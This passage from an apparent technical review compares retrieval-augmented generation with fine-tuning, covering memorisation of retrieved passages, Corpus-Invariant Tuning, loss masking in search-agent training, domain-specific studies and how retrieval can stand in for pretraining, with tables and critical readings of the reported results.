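| Natural Questions | 2017, then 2018 | 63.6% | 76.3% |
| Natural Questions | 2018 only | 65.2% | 30.2% |
| TriviaQA | 2017, then 2018 | 78.1% | 80.8% |
| TriviaQA | 2018 only | 78.7% | 41.0% |

The large difference in overlap suggests that the transferred model retained content from the 2017 version, but it does not show that this caused the lower accuracy. On Natural Questions, the transferred model gave overlapping wrong answers to 0.364 × 76.3%, or about 28%, of all questions, compared with 11% for the model trained only on the 2018 version. If all those extra errors had replaced right answers, accuracy would have fallen by 17 points. It fell by 1.6 because the transferred model made far fewer other errors (9% of questions against 24%). The old content therefore seems mostly to have changed which wrong answer the model gave.

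The overlap measure may also count copying as memorisation. Most Wikipedia articles change little in a year, so a wrong name copied from the 2018 passage could often appear in the 2017 one too. Counting only answers that appear in the old passage but not the new one would test memorisation better.

The retriever may also explain part of the loss. The gap between the two models was 1.6 points with correct passages and 2.7 points when each model retrieved its own.

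### Corpus-Invariant Tuning

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Corpus-Invariant Tuning (CIT), penalises the reader when training changes how well it can predict the retrieved passages. The total loss is

L = L_QA + α × Σ [log p(passage; current weights) − log p(passage; original weights)]²

L_QA is the ordinary loss on the answer. The sum is over the passages retrieved for the question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The "original weights" are the reader's weights before this training. The researchers estimate p by hiding several spans of a passage and measuring the probability that the reader fills them in correctly.

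If the log-probability of a passage rises from −40 to −37, the passage becomes about 20 times as likely, and the penalty is 3² = 9 before weighting. A fall to −43 gives the same penalty because the difference is squared, so CIT discourages the reader from forgetting passages as well as from memorising them. It does not directly stop the reader from storing the answer to a training question.

| Test | Without CIT | With CIT |
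|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 2017 in training and test | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Natural Questions, 2017 then tested on 2018 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| Natural Questions, further tuned on 2018 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| TriviaQA, 2017 in training and test | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| TriviaQA, 2017 then tested on 2018 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| TriviaQA, further tuned on 2018 | 76.8 | 77.4 |

CIT helped almost exclusively when the documents changed, which is good evidence that it does more than improve training in general. But the gains were small, especially on TriviaQA, where changing the documents lowered the score by only 0.4 points without CIT.

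To test Atlas-XL and the smaller Atlas-base on unfamiliar subjects, the researchers trained them on Natural Questions and then evaluated them on RobustQA, a benchmark with eight domains that each have their own documents. The scores measure word overlap.

| Domain | Atlas-XL | Atlas-XL with CIT | Atlas-base | Atlas-base with CIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 41.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Web search | 61.0 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
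| Finance | 19.9 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| Lifestyle | 32.0 | 33.8 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Recreation | 27.9 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Technology | 22.2 | 22.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Science | 24.8 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| Writing | 36.7 | 37.0 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| Average | 33.2 | 35.4 | 28.3 | 30.5 |

Atlas-base and Atlas-XL both gained 2.2 points on average, but in different domains. Web-search questions accounted for 60% of Atlas-XL's total gain, and without them its average gain would be 1.0 point. Atlas-base gained most on science and writing. The researchers suggest that CIT helps more in domains that overlap with Wikipedia, such as lifestyle, than in biomedicine. Atlas-base's results fit this explanation, but Atlas-XL gained more on biomedical questions than on lifestyle ones.

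They also trained a model on each RobustQA domain, tested it on every other domain, and divided its score by that of a model trained on the test domain. With α at 0.3, this ratio improved for every pair of domains. Much larger values of α made transfer worse, perhaps because the reader then failed to learn facts useful in many domains.

Better retrieval may explain part of CIT's success. The share of questions in Natural Questions for which the top ten passages included the answer rose from 79.7% to 85.2%. If the reader cannot rely on memorised text, training has to improve the retriever instead. Many current systems keep the retriever fixed, so they would not get this benefit.

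### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

CIT adds a penalty to stop the reader from learning the passages. A simpler precaution is to exclude the passages from the training loss. Lee and colleagues had already found that Llama 3.1 used passages less well when the loss covered the passage as well as the answer. Excluding them matters even more for search agents, because they run several searches while they reason, and much of the text in a training example comes from the search engine.

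In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent with reinforcement learning. The model reasons, writes a query between two markers, receives three passages and repeats these steps until it answers or reaches a limit of four actions. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. One question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search incorrectly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the perfume, identified the singer as Britney Spears, and then searched for her birthplace, which is McComb, Mississippi.

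Search-R1 excludes retrieved tokens from the loss, a step called masking. Leaving out the limits that its training algorithm places on each update, the loss for one attempt is

−Σ m × A × log p(token | earlier text) / Σ m

Here the mask m is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one, and A is the advantage, which is positive when the attempt went better than expected. If an attempt contains 100 tokens the model wrote and 400 from Wikipedia, four-fifths of the terms would come from retrieved text without the mask. Training would then make the model more likely to recite the passages after a right answer, and worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia prose after a wrong one.

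Masking raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%, and scores improved on all seven. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 26.2% to 30.3%, although the unmasked model did slightly better on two sets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine, also reports unstable training and lower scores without the mask for Llama 3.2 3B.

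These experiments support masking for training agents, but they provide little evidence about memorisation. The 7B model gained about 10 points on the two question sets it had trained on and 8 on the other five, and all seven tests used the same 2018 Wikipedia. Changing the collection after training could show whether the unmasked model had stored more of the old text.

Masking is now common in supervised training too. *MaskSearch* (2025) and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) use it for supervised and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model draws from them and writes in its own words.

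### Rewards for answers from memory

A model trained with a mask can still earn rewards with answers it already knew. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 Wikipedia collection that many such studies use. For 3,321 of them, the collection lacked documents that the question writers had marked as necessary.

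The Search-R1 method still produced at least one right answer to 1,697 of those questions. For 831 of them, every attempt was right, so the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from them. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so training may have rewarded recall or guessing on almost 10% of the training questions. Some of those answers could have come from other passages, since the collection may still have contained evidence when a document was missing.

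Restoring the missing documents to the training collection raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice between four training algorithms did. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the affected questions, the choice of training collection made little difference. Before training, an operator can likewise check that the documents contain the information each question needs.

In an extreme case, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, replaced the search results in training with random passages, and the agent soon learned not to search. It averaged 24.1%, against 43.0% for an agent trained with a good search engine.

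### New questions, new search engines and new facts

Search-R1 was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested on both and on five other question sets. The averages below, calculated from its results with Qwen 2.5 7B, show the two training datasets and the five other sets separately.

| Model | Two sets used in training | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 15.9% | 19.0% |
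| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Untuned, with passages | 32.4% | 29.6% |
| Search-R1 | 45.7% | 42.1% |

Search-R1 led the untuned model with passages by 12.5 points on the new question sets, almost as much as on the familiar ones (13.3). The gains from training therefore carried over to new questions, though the documents were the same.

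Its agents also worked with a different search engine. When one trained on the 2018 Wikipedia switched from its usual engine to Google Search, its score rose from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, and from 26.5% to 60.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The test had no untuned model for comparison, so it shows that a trained agent can use a better search engine but not that training improved this ability.

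Offline training can also prepare an agent for the live web. *SearchGym* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated collection. The agent beat ASearcher, which was trained on the web, by 3.9 points on one live-web test and 17.0 on another. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the simulated training may not explain the whole gap.

Questions about new facts were harder in *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which compares dated copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generates questions about what changed between them. One set covers late 2021 and the other mid-2025, after the tested models' training data ended. The table compares Search-R1 with ordinary RAG, both using Qwen 2.5 7B.

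| Questions in each set | RAG, 2021 | Search-R1, 2021 | RAG, 2025 | Search-R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 about a single fact | 66.0% | 68.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| 100 with several conditions | 37.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 31.0% |
| 50 with vaguer conditions and an extra step | 18.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Average of the three rows | 40.3% | 51.2% | 22.4% | 25.0% |

Search-R1's lead fell from 10.9 points to 2.6. These averages give the 50 hardest questions as much weight as the 150 easiest. If every question counts equally, the lead fell from about 10 points to less than one point (two questions out of 300). The trained agent was still better at questions that required several facts, but worse at looking up a single new fact.

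The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also did worse than RAG on single new facts, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama agent did better. Lost memory does not explain the whole fall in scores. Without retrieval, the 7B model's score dropped by only 10 points between the two sets, while Search-R1's dropped by 26. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the 2025 questions may be harder, and that search engines have little text about new and obscure subjects.

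### Supervised and reinforcement-trained models

In the Search-R1 results, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without search scored nearly the same on the familiar question sets, but reinforcement learning was almost 10 points ahead on the new ones. This fits the common claim that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but the supervised model was a weak baseline. It scored 12.1% on PopQA, close to the untuned model without passages (14.0%) and far below the untuned model with passages (39.2%), so it probably answered closed-book and never learned to use retrieved text.

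Fairer comparisons train both kinds of model to search. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 22.4 on seven benchmarks after supervised training, 33.6 after reinforcement learning and 35.2 after both in that order. *MEM1* (2025) reports a much larger difference when the prompt contains more questions than in training. With two questions per prompt, the reinforcement-trained model got an average of 0.71 right and the supervised one 0.43. With six, the figures were 1.63 and 0.09. The supervised model had evidently learned a procedure that failed on longer tasks, but this result does not show how either model would handle new documents.

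*ProRetrieval* (2026) found no such collapse. It trains models to write small search programs and tests them on queries that people wrote to differ from the training set. On shopping queries, reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 12.9 points on familiar queries and 10.0 on unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement-trained model scored 2.6 points lower on unfamiliar queries than on familiar ones. This implies that the supervised model's score did not fall, so it generalised at least as well, despite being less accurate on both sets.

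Training data may matter more than the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks when the data are suitable, though its experiments did not focus on search. Reinforcement learning can also produce narrow skills. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to answer questions with search results. Its accuracy on that task rose by 15 points, and its average on four other tasks, such as shopping and simple games, rose by 6. But its score on one of those four, a text simulation of household chores, fell from 26.6% to 16.8%.

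## Comparisons in particular domains: retrieval, fine-tuning or both

A full comparison of retrieval and fine-tuning tests both the untuned and the fine-tuned model, each with and without retrieved passages. A company that already has a search engine mainly needs to know how much fine-tuning improves the answers when the passages are in the prompt. This improvement is often smaller than the improvement from fine-tuning without retrieval, because training and retrieval can supply the same knowledge.

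Three studies ran all four tests. *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) used questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. *Evaluating RAG System Performance* (Dige, Willes and Emerson) used decisions of an Ontario court. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* used 14 past exam papers for US reactor operators.

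Other comparisons are less complete. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025) always gave the model passages. Cai, Wu and colleagues (*Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems*, 2025) compared a small tuned model with a larger untuned one on customer-service conversations. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, 2025) trained a model to memorise two IBM manuals.

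The scores below use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and test | Model | Training data | Untuned, no passages | Untuned, passages | Tuned, no passages | Tuned, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues, PopQA | StableLM2 1.6B | Questions generated from Wikipedia summaries | 17.0% | 76.1% | 21.8% | 82.1% |
| Soudani and colleagues, PopQA | Llama 3 8B | As above | 32.5% | 81.3% | 32.8% | 81.5% |
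| Dige and colleagues, new court decisions | Llama 3 8B | 630 examples from 500 decisions | 0.291 | 0.524 | 0.356 | 0.580 |
| Reactor licensing study | Gemma 4 31B | 3,577 exam questions | 51.9% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 79.8% |
| Lawton and colleagues, HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, averaged | One pass through the training set | – | 10.3% | – | 28.4% |
| Lawton and colleagues, PopQA | As above | One pass through the training set | – | 12.6% | – | 32.1% |
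| Cai and colleagues, customer service | GPT-3.5 untuned, GPT-2 tuned | 1,926 conversations | 0.382 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.590 |
| Bhushan and colleagues, first manual | Mistral 7B | 4,122 question-answer pairs; 18,986 for the last column | – | 68.9% | 71.1% | 77.6% |

Retrieval alone beat fine-tuning alone by a wide margin on obscure facts and court decisions, where a particular document held the answer. Fine-tuning alone did better on the reactor exams. Its training questions came from the official question banks that also supplied most of the exam, while retrieval drew on general engineering handbooks.

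### How much the two methods overlap

On the reactor exams, fine-tuning alone added 23.7 points and retrieval alone added 10.3. Together they added 27.8 points, less than the 34.0 expected if their benefits had not overlapped. Retrieval added only 4.2 points to the fine-tuned model's score.

Dige and colleagues found a stronger overlap between the benefits of retrieval and training when the developer had trained the model on newer data. They asked two versions of GPT-4 about news articles from September to December 2023. One version's training data ended in April 2023 and the other's in December. Without retrieved passages, the newer version scored 0.377 and the older one 0.292. With passages, they scored 0.514 and 0.500, so retrieval made up for most of the older version's missing knowledge. The versions may differ in other ways, but a company that can search recent documents seems to gain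 little from a model with newer training data.

In the court test, by contrast, fine-tuning helped about as much with passages (0.056) as without them (0.065). This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model something other than the facts in the passages.

### Facts, format or reasoning

In the court test, the closed-book gain was 0.052 on decisions used in training and 0.065 on later decisions the model had never seen. Dige and colleagues attribute the gain to new knowledge in the weights, but the model can't have memorised the facts of the later cases, so it more likely learned general points of law or how to write the expected kind of answer. The scoring rewards resemblance to a reference answer as well as factual agreement, which may also explain why GPT-4 with passages (0.496) scored lower than the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.524).

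Cai and colleagues also used a score that mixes style with substance:

score = ½ × (BLEU/100 + BERTScore) + inform rate

BLEU and BERTScore measure how closely a reply matches the human agent's in wording and meaning, and the inform rate measures how often it gives the information the customer wanted. Without passages, the tuned GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on BLEU and BERTScore, but its inform rate was only 1.1%. With passages, it was also more useful than GPT-3.5, with an inform rate of 14.5% against 5.9% for GPT-3.5 with five worked examples in the prompt. The experiment did not include an untuned GPT-2 or a tuned GPT-3.5, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

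Format probably explains much of the gain that Lawton and colleagues found, since their main measure requires an exact match. Ding and colleagues saw a similar jump on HotpotQA after training a model with passages meant for other questions. Better reading can't fully explain the PopQA results either. The tuned models answered 32.1% of the questions correctly, but the search found the labelled passage for only 17.4%. The models must have answered at least 14.7% of the questions from memory, from other passages or by guessing, and without a closed-book test there is no way to tell which.

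The reactor result is similarly uncertain because the training answers were step-by-step explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, so Gemma may have learned a better way to work through exam questions as well as more physics. Untuned Gemma scored 71.3% on questions with a figure and 47.2% on those without. Tuning lowered the first score to 65.4% and raised the second to 78.1%. The two groups cover different topics, but the low text-only score suggests that something besides missing knowledge may have held the untuned model back. Training another copy on the correct answer letters alone would show how much the explanations contributed.

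### Stronger models and better searches leave less to gain

Soudani and colleagues tested 12 models on three sets of questions, always including the Wikipedia summary of the right subject in the prompt. Averaged by model size, their results show that fine-tuning added 5.5 points for the seven models with up to 3 billion parameters and 0.1 points for the five larger ones. They conclude that fine-tuning makes larger models worse at using passages, but their results for these models are mixed. Scores fell in ten of the 15 comparisons, while Zephyr 7B and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 each gained 3 to 5 points on two of the three sets.

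Improving the prompt also reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. With one passage from an ordinary search, tuning raised StableLM2's PopQA score from 55.7% to 61.4%. With three passages, the untuned model scored 64.0% and the tuned one 65.3%. Soudani and colleagues then identified the sentence that best matched the question and repeated its passage at the top of the prompt. The untuned model then scored 66.0%, slightly above the tuned model's 65.3%. A developer can try both changes in an afternoon, before generating any training data.

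The weaker model gained more in the experiments by Lawton and colleagues too. On HotpotQA, tuning the reader added about 21 points for Mistral 7B and 15 for Llama 3 8B, which cut Llama's lead from about 10 points to 3.

They also compared ways of training the retriever along with the reader.

| Training | HotpotQA, exact match | Hours | PopQA, exact match | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 0 | 12.6% | 0 |
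| Retriever only | 11.1% | 3.5 | 18.2% | 0.4 |
| Reader only | 28.4% | 23.8 | 32.1% | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 27.4 | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly (two methods) | 29.1–29.5% | 49 | 41.4–41.6% | 8 |
| Reader first, then retriever | 30.0% | 61.0 | 41.0% | 9.4 |

The last three approaches were about equally accurate, so the one that needs the least compute is the obvious choice if the training data label the right passage for each question. The other two don't need these labels. Less than half an hour of retriever training added 8.5 points to the tuned reader's score on PopQA, but less than one point on HotpotQA.

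Search quality mattered even more in customer service. When Cai and colleagues gave their tuned model the correct passages instead of the retrieved ones, its score rose from 0.590 to 0.992. That increase is about four times the model's lead over GPT-3.5 with retrieved passages.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether larger models gain less from fine-tuning. Uzunoglu and colleagues' larger models gained less than their smaller ones, but Lee and colleagues' largest models still improved, and Gemma, with 31 billion parameters, gained 17.5 points on the reactor exams with passages in the prompt. The difference may reflect how well each model did before training. Untuned Gemma scored 62.3% with passages, while Uzunoglu and colleagues' largest model already scored 85.4%. A developer can therefore learn more from testing the current model with passages than from its size.

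### Tuning with or without passages in the examples

The best model in the reactor study was trained on questions alone and received passages only during testing. The researchers also trained two models using a variant of RAFT that included retrieved passages in every example. These did slightly worse, even though the same search engine supplied the passages in training and testing.

| Training | Fixed-size chunks | Chunks that follow the handbook's sections |
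|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Questions only | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Questions with passages | 77.5% | 75.5% |

The researchers suspect a mismatch in the training examples. Gemini wrote its explanations from three passages found by one search method, but Gemma received four passages found by another. If an explanation relied on a fact missing from Gemma's passages, training rewarded Gemma for stating it without support. The researchers have not tested this, though they could start by measuring how often the two sets of passages overlap.

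Matching the passages in training to those in use may matter more than ensuring that they fully support every target answer. Cai and colleagues trained one customer-service model on the passages that annotators had marked as necessary for the human agent's reply, and another on whatever the search returned. The search results must often have lacked facts in the reply, because the top product result was correct only about 5% of the time. But the second model scored higher, 0.590 against 0.517, when both used search results.

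Fine-tuning a model without passages can seriously damage its ability to use them if too many weights are changed. When Soudani and colleagues updated all of StableLM2's weights on question-answer pairs, its closed-book score on PopQA rose from 17.0% to 25.7%, but its score with the right passage fell from 76.1% to 32.5%. With a form of LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, the model scored 21.8% closed-book and 82.1% with the right passage. LoRA stored fewer facts but preserved the model's ability to use passages, so developers should test a tuned model with passages even if they tuned it to improve its memory.

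### Differences too small to trust

Many of these gains are close to the size of the random error. Dige and colleagues had 86 questions about new court decisions, and they estimate a standard deviation of 0.020 for the untuned model's score with passages and 0.024 for the tuned model's. Treating the two errors as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.020² + 0.024²) ≈ 0.031

The gain of 0.056 is 1.8 times this, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise.

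A tuned model's score can also vary between training runs because of the order of the examples and other random choices, and more test questions would not remove this variation. The reactor researchers trained each model only once. They note that models trained with passages did worse for both reactor types and both kinds of chunk, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the four comparisons were independent. But the same question-only model appears in all four, so one lucky training run could explain every result. The preference for fixed-size chunks after tuning is based on equally small differences.

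The reactor scores could also be somewhat high because the training and exam questions came from the same banks. The researchers removed exact copies from the training data, then looked for near-copies of the 124 exam questions that had no exact match. Dropping 93 suspicious ones left the best score almost unchanged. They did not check for near-copies of the other 573 questions, so the training data could also contain reworded versions of those.

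A small trial is enough to check that a training program runs. In *FedRAG*, Fajardo, Emerson and colleagues (2025) use a "lightweight experiment" to show that their software can tune a RAG system. But a company deciding whether to pay for tuning needs several training runs and enough questions to detect the smallest gain that would justify the cost.

### The case for deliberate memorisation

A model that has memorised a manual can answer when the search fails. Bhushan and colleagues tried to train a model to do this without making it worse at reading retrieved text. They used two manuals that IBM published in 2024, after Mistral 7B's training data ended, and had a larger model generate questions and answers from them.

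Their method, PA-RAG, extends RAFT. For each question, the larger model writes several answers that differ in style and content, 4.6 on average. Each answer becomes a separate training example, with the source passage randomly included in or left out of the prompt, so the model tends to be trained on the same question both with and without the source. To limit forgetting, the researchers mix in general questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with the untuned model's replies as the targets. They also add a phrase to each question about the manuals to say where it comes from.

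The table gives the results for the first manual. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

| Model | Recall, all questions | Search failed | Search succeeded | Change in average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with passages | 68.9% | 57.7% | 76.1% | – |
| Tuned on questions alone, no passages | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.3% | −5.7 |
| Same model, with passages | 68.1% | 68.0% | 68.2% | −5.7 |
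| RAFT | 70.6% | 67.0% | 73.0% | −5.4 |
| PA-RAG | 77.6% | 73.4% | 80.3% | −1.2 |

PA-RAG's recall was 7 points higher than RAFT's, a relative gain of 10%. PA-RAG did better whether or not the search succeeded, and it lost much less general ability. On short factual questions about the second manual, where an answer can't score well just by sharing common words with the reference, recall after a failed search rose from 46.3% for the untuned model to 64.8%.

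Most of the benefit came from the multiple answers. Without them, recall on the first manual fell to 72.0%. They may have helped partly by covering more of the manual, since the training text included 94% of its words with them and 84% without. The general questions had almost no effect on recall, but leaving them out increased the loss on general tests from 1.2 points to 3.1.

Another experiment shows why each question should appear in training both with and without its source. Bhushan and colleagues trained a model without the source passages for chapters 1 to 3 and always with them for chapters 4 and 5. When the search failed on chapters 4 and 5, the model's recall was 68.1%, compared with 75.0% for PA-RAG. When the search succeeded on chapters 1 to 3, its recall was 76.0%, compared with 79.9%. The model had apparently stored less of the chapters whose passages were always supplied, and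 learned to make less use of passages about the others. The first effect resembles the "contextual shadowing" that Park and colleagues found with invented news.

These results support memorisation for a fixed set of documents, but the test conditions favoured it. The larger model wrote 5,122 questions about 76 pages, or about 67 per page, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so many test questions must closely resemble training questions. The test also did not measure what happens when IBM revises a manual and the memorised answers become wrong.

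The search also performed poorly; the scores imply that it failed on about 39% of the questions about the first manual. When it succeeded, the untuned model's recall was 76.1%, close to PA-RAG's overall 77.6%. Questions on which the search fails may be harder in other ways, but a better search engine might have produced much of PA-RAG's improvement and would still work after the manual was revised.

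Memorisation helped little when the model had probably already learned the material. On 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, recall was 46.7% for the untuned model, 47.7% for PA-RAG and 35.7% for RAFT. RAFT's low figure may reflect different wording more than wrong answers, because a Llama model used as a judge accepted 78% of each model's replies.

### When retrieval can replace stored knowledge

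Developers of new models face a similar choice on a larger scale. They can use a body of text for pretraining, or keep it in a searchable collection. Singh and colleagues compared these uses in models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They measured how well each model predicted the right answer with retrieval, then estimated how much pretraining a model of the same size would need to do as well without it. If D is the number of tokens the model trained on, D′ the number it would have needed and R the size of the collection, then

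pretraining tokens saved per token in the collection = (D′ − D) / R

For example, suppose a model trained on 10 billion tokens that retrieves from a collection of 1 billion tokens does as well as a model trained on 14 billion tokens without retrieval. Each token in the collection then replaces four tokens of pretraining.

Retrieval became an efficient substitute for more pretraining once a model had trained on about 5 tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), or about 5 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. Below this point, more pretraining was the better use of text. Commercial language models are trained far beyond it, but their gains from retrieval may still be small. Extra pretraining helps less the longer a model trains, so even a small improvement from retrieval can equal a large amount of pretraining.

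In the median case, a collection with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. Larger collections, up to 20 times that size, added little.

Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models with little pretraining, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more pretraining. The two measures can differ because a passage can make the right answer more probable while still leaving a wrong answer ahead of it. The larger models were better at using the extra information to choose correctly.
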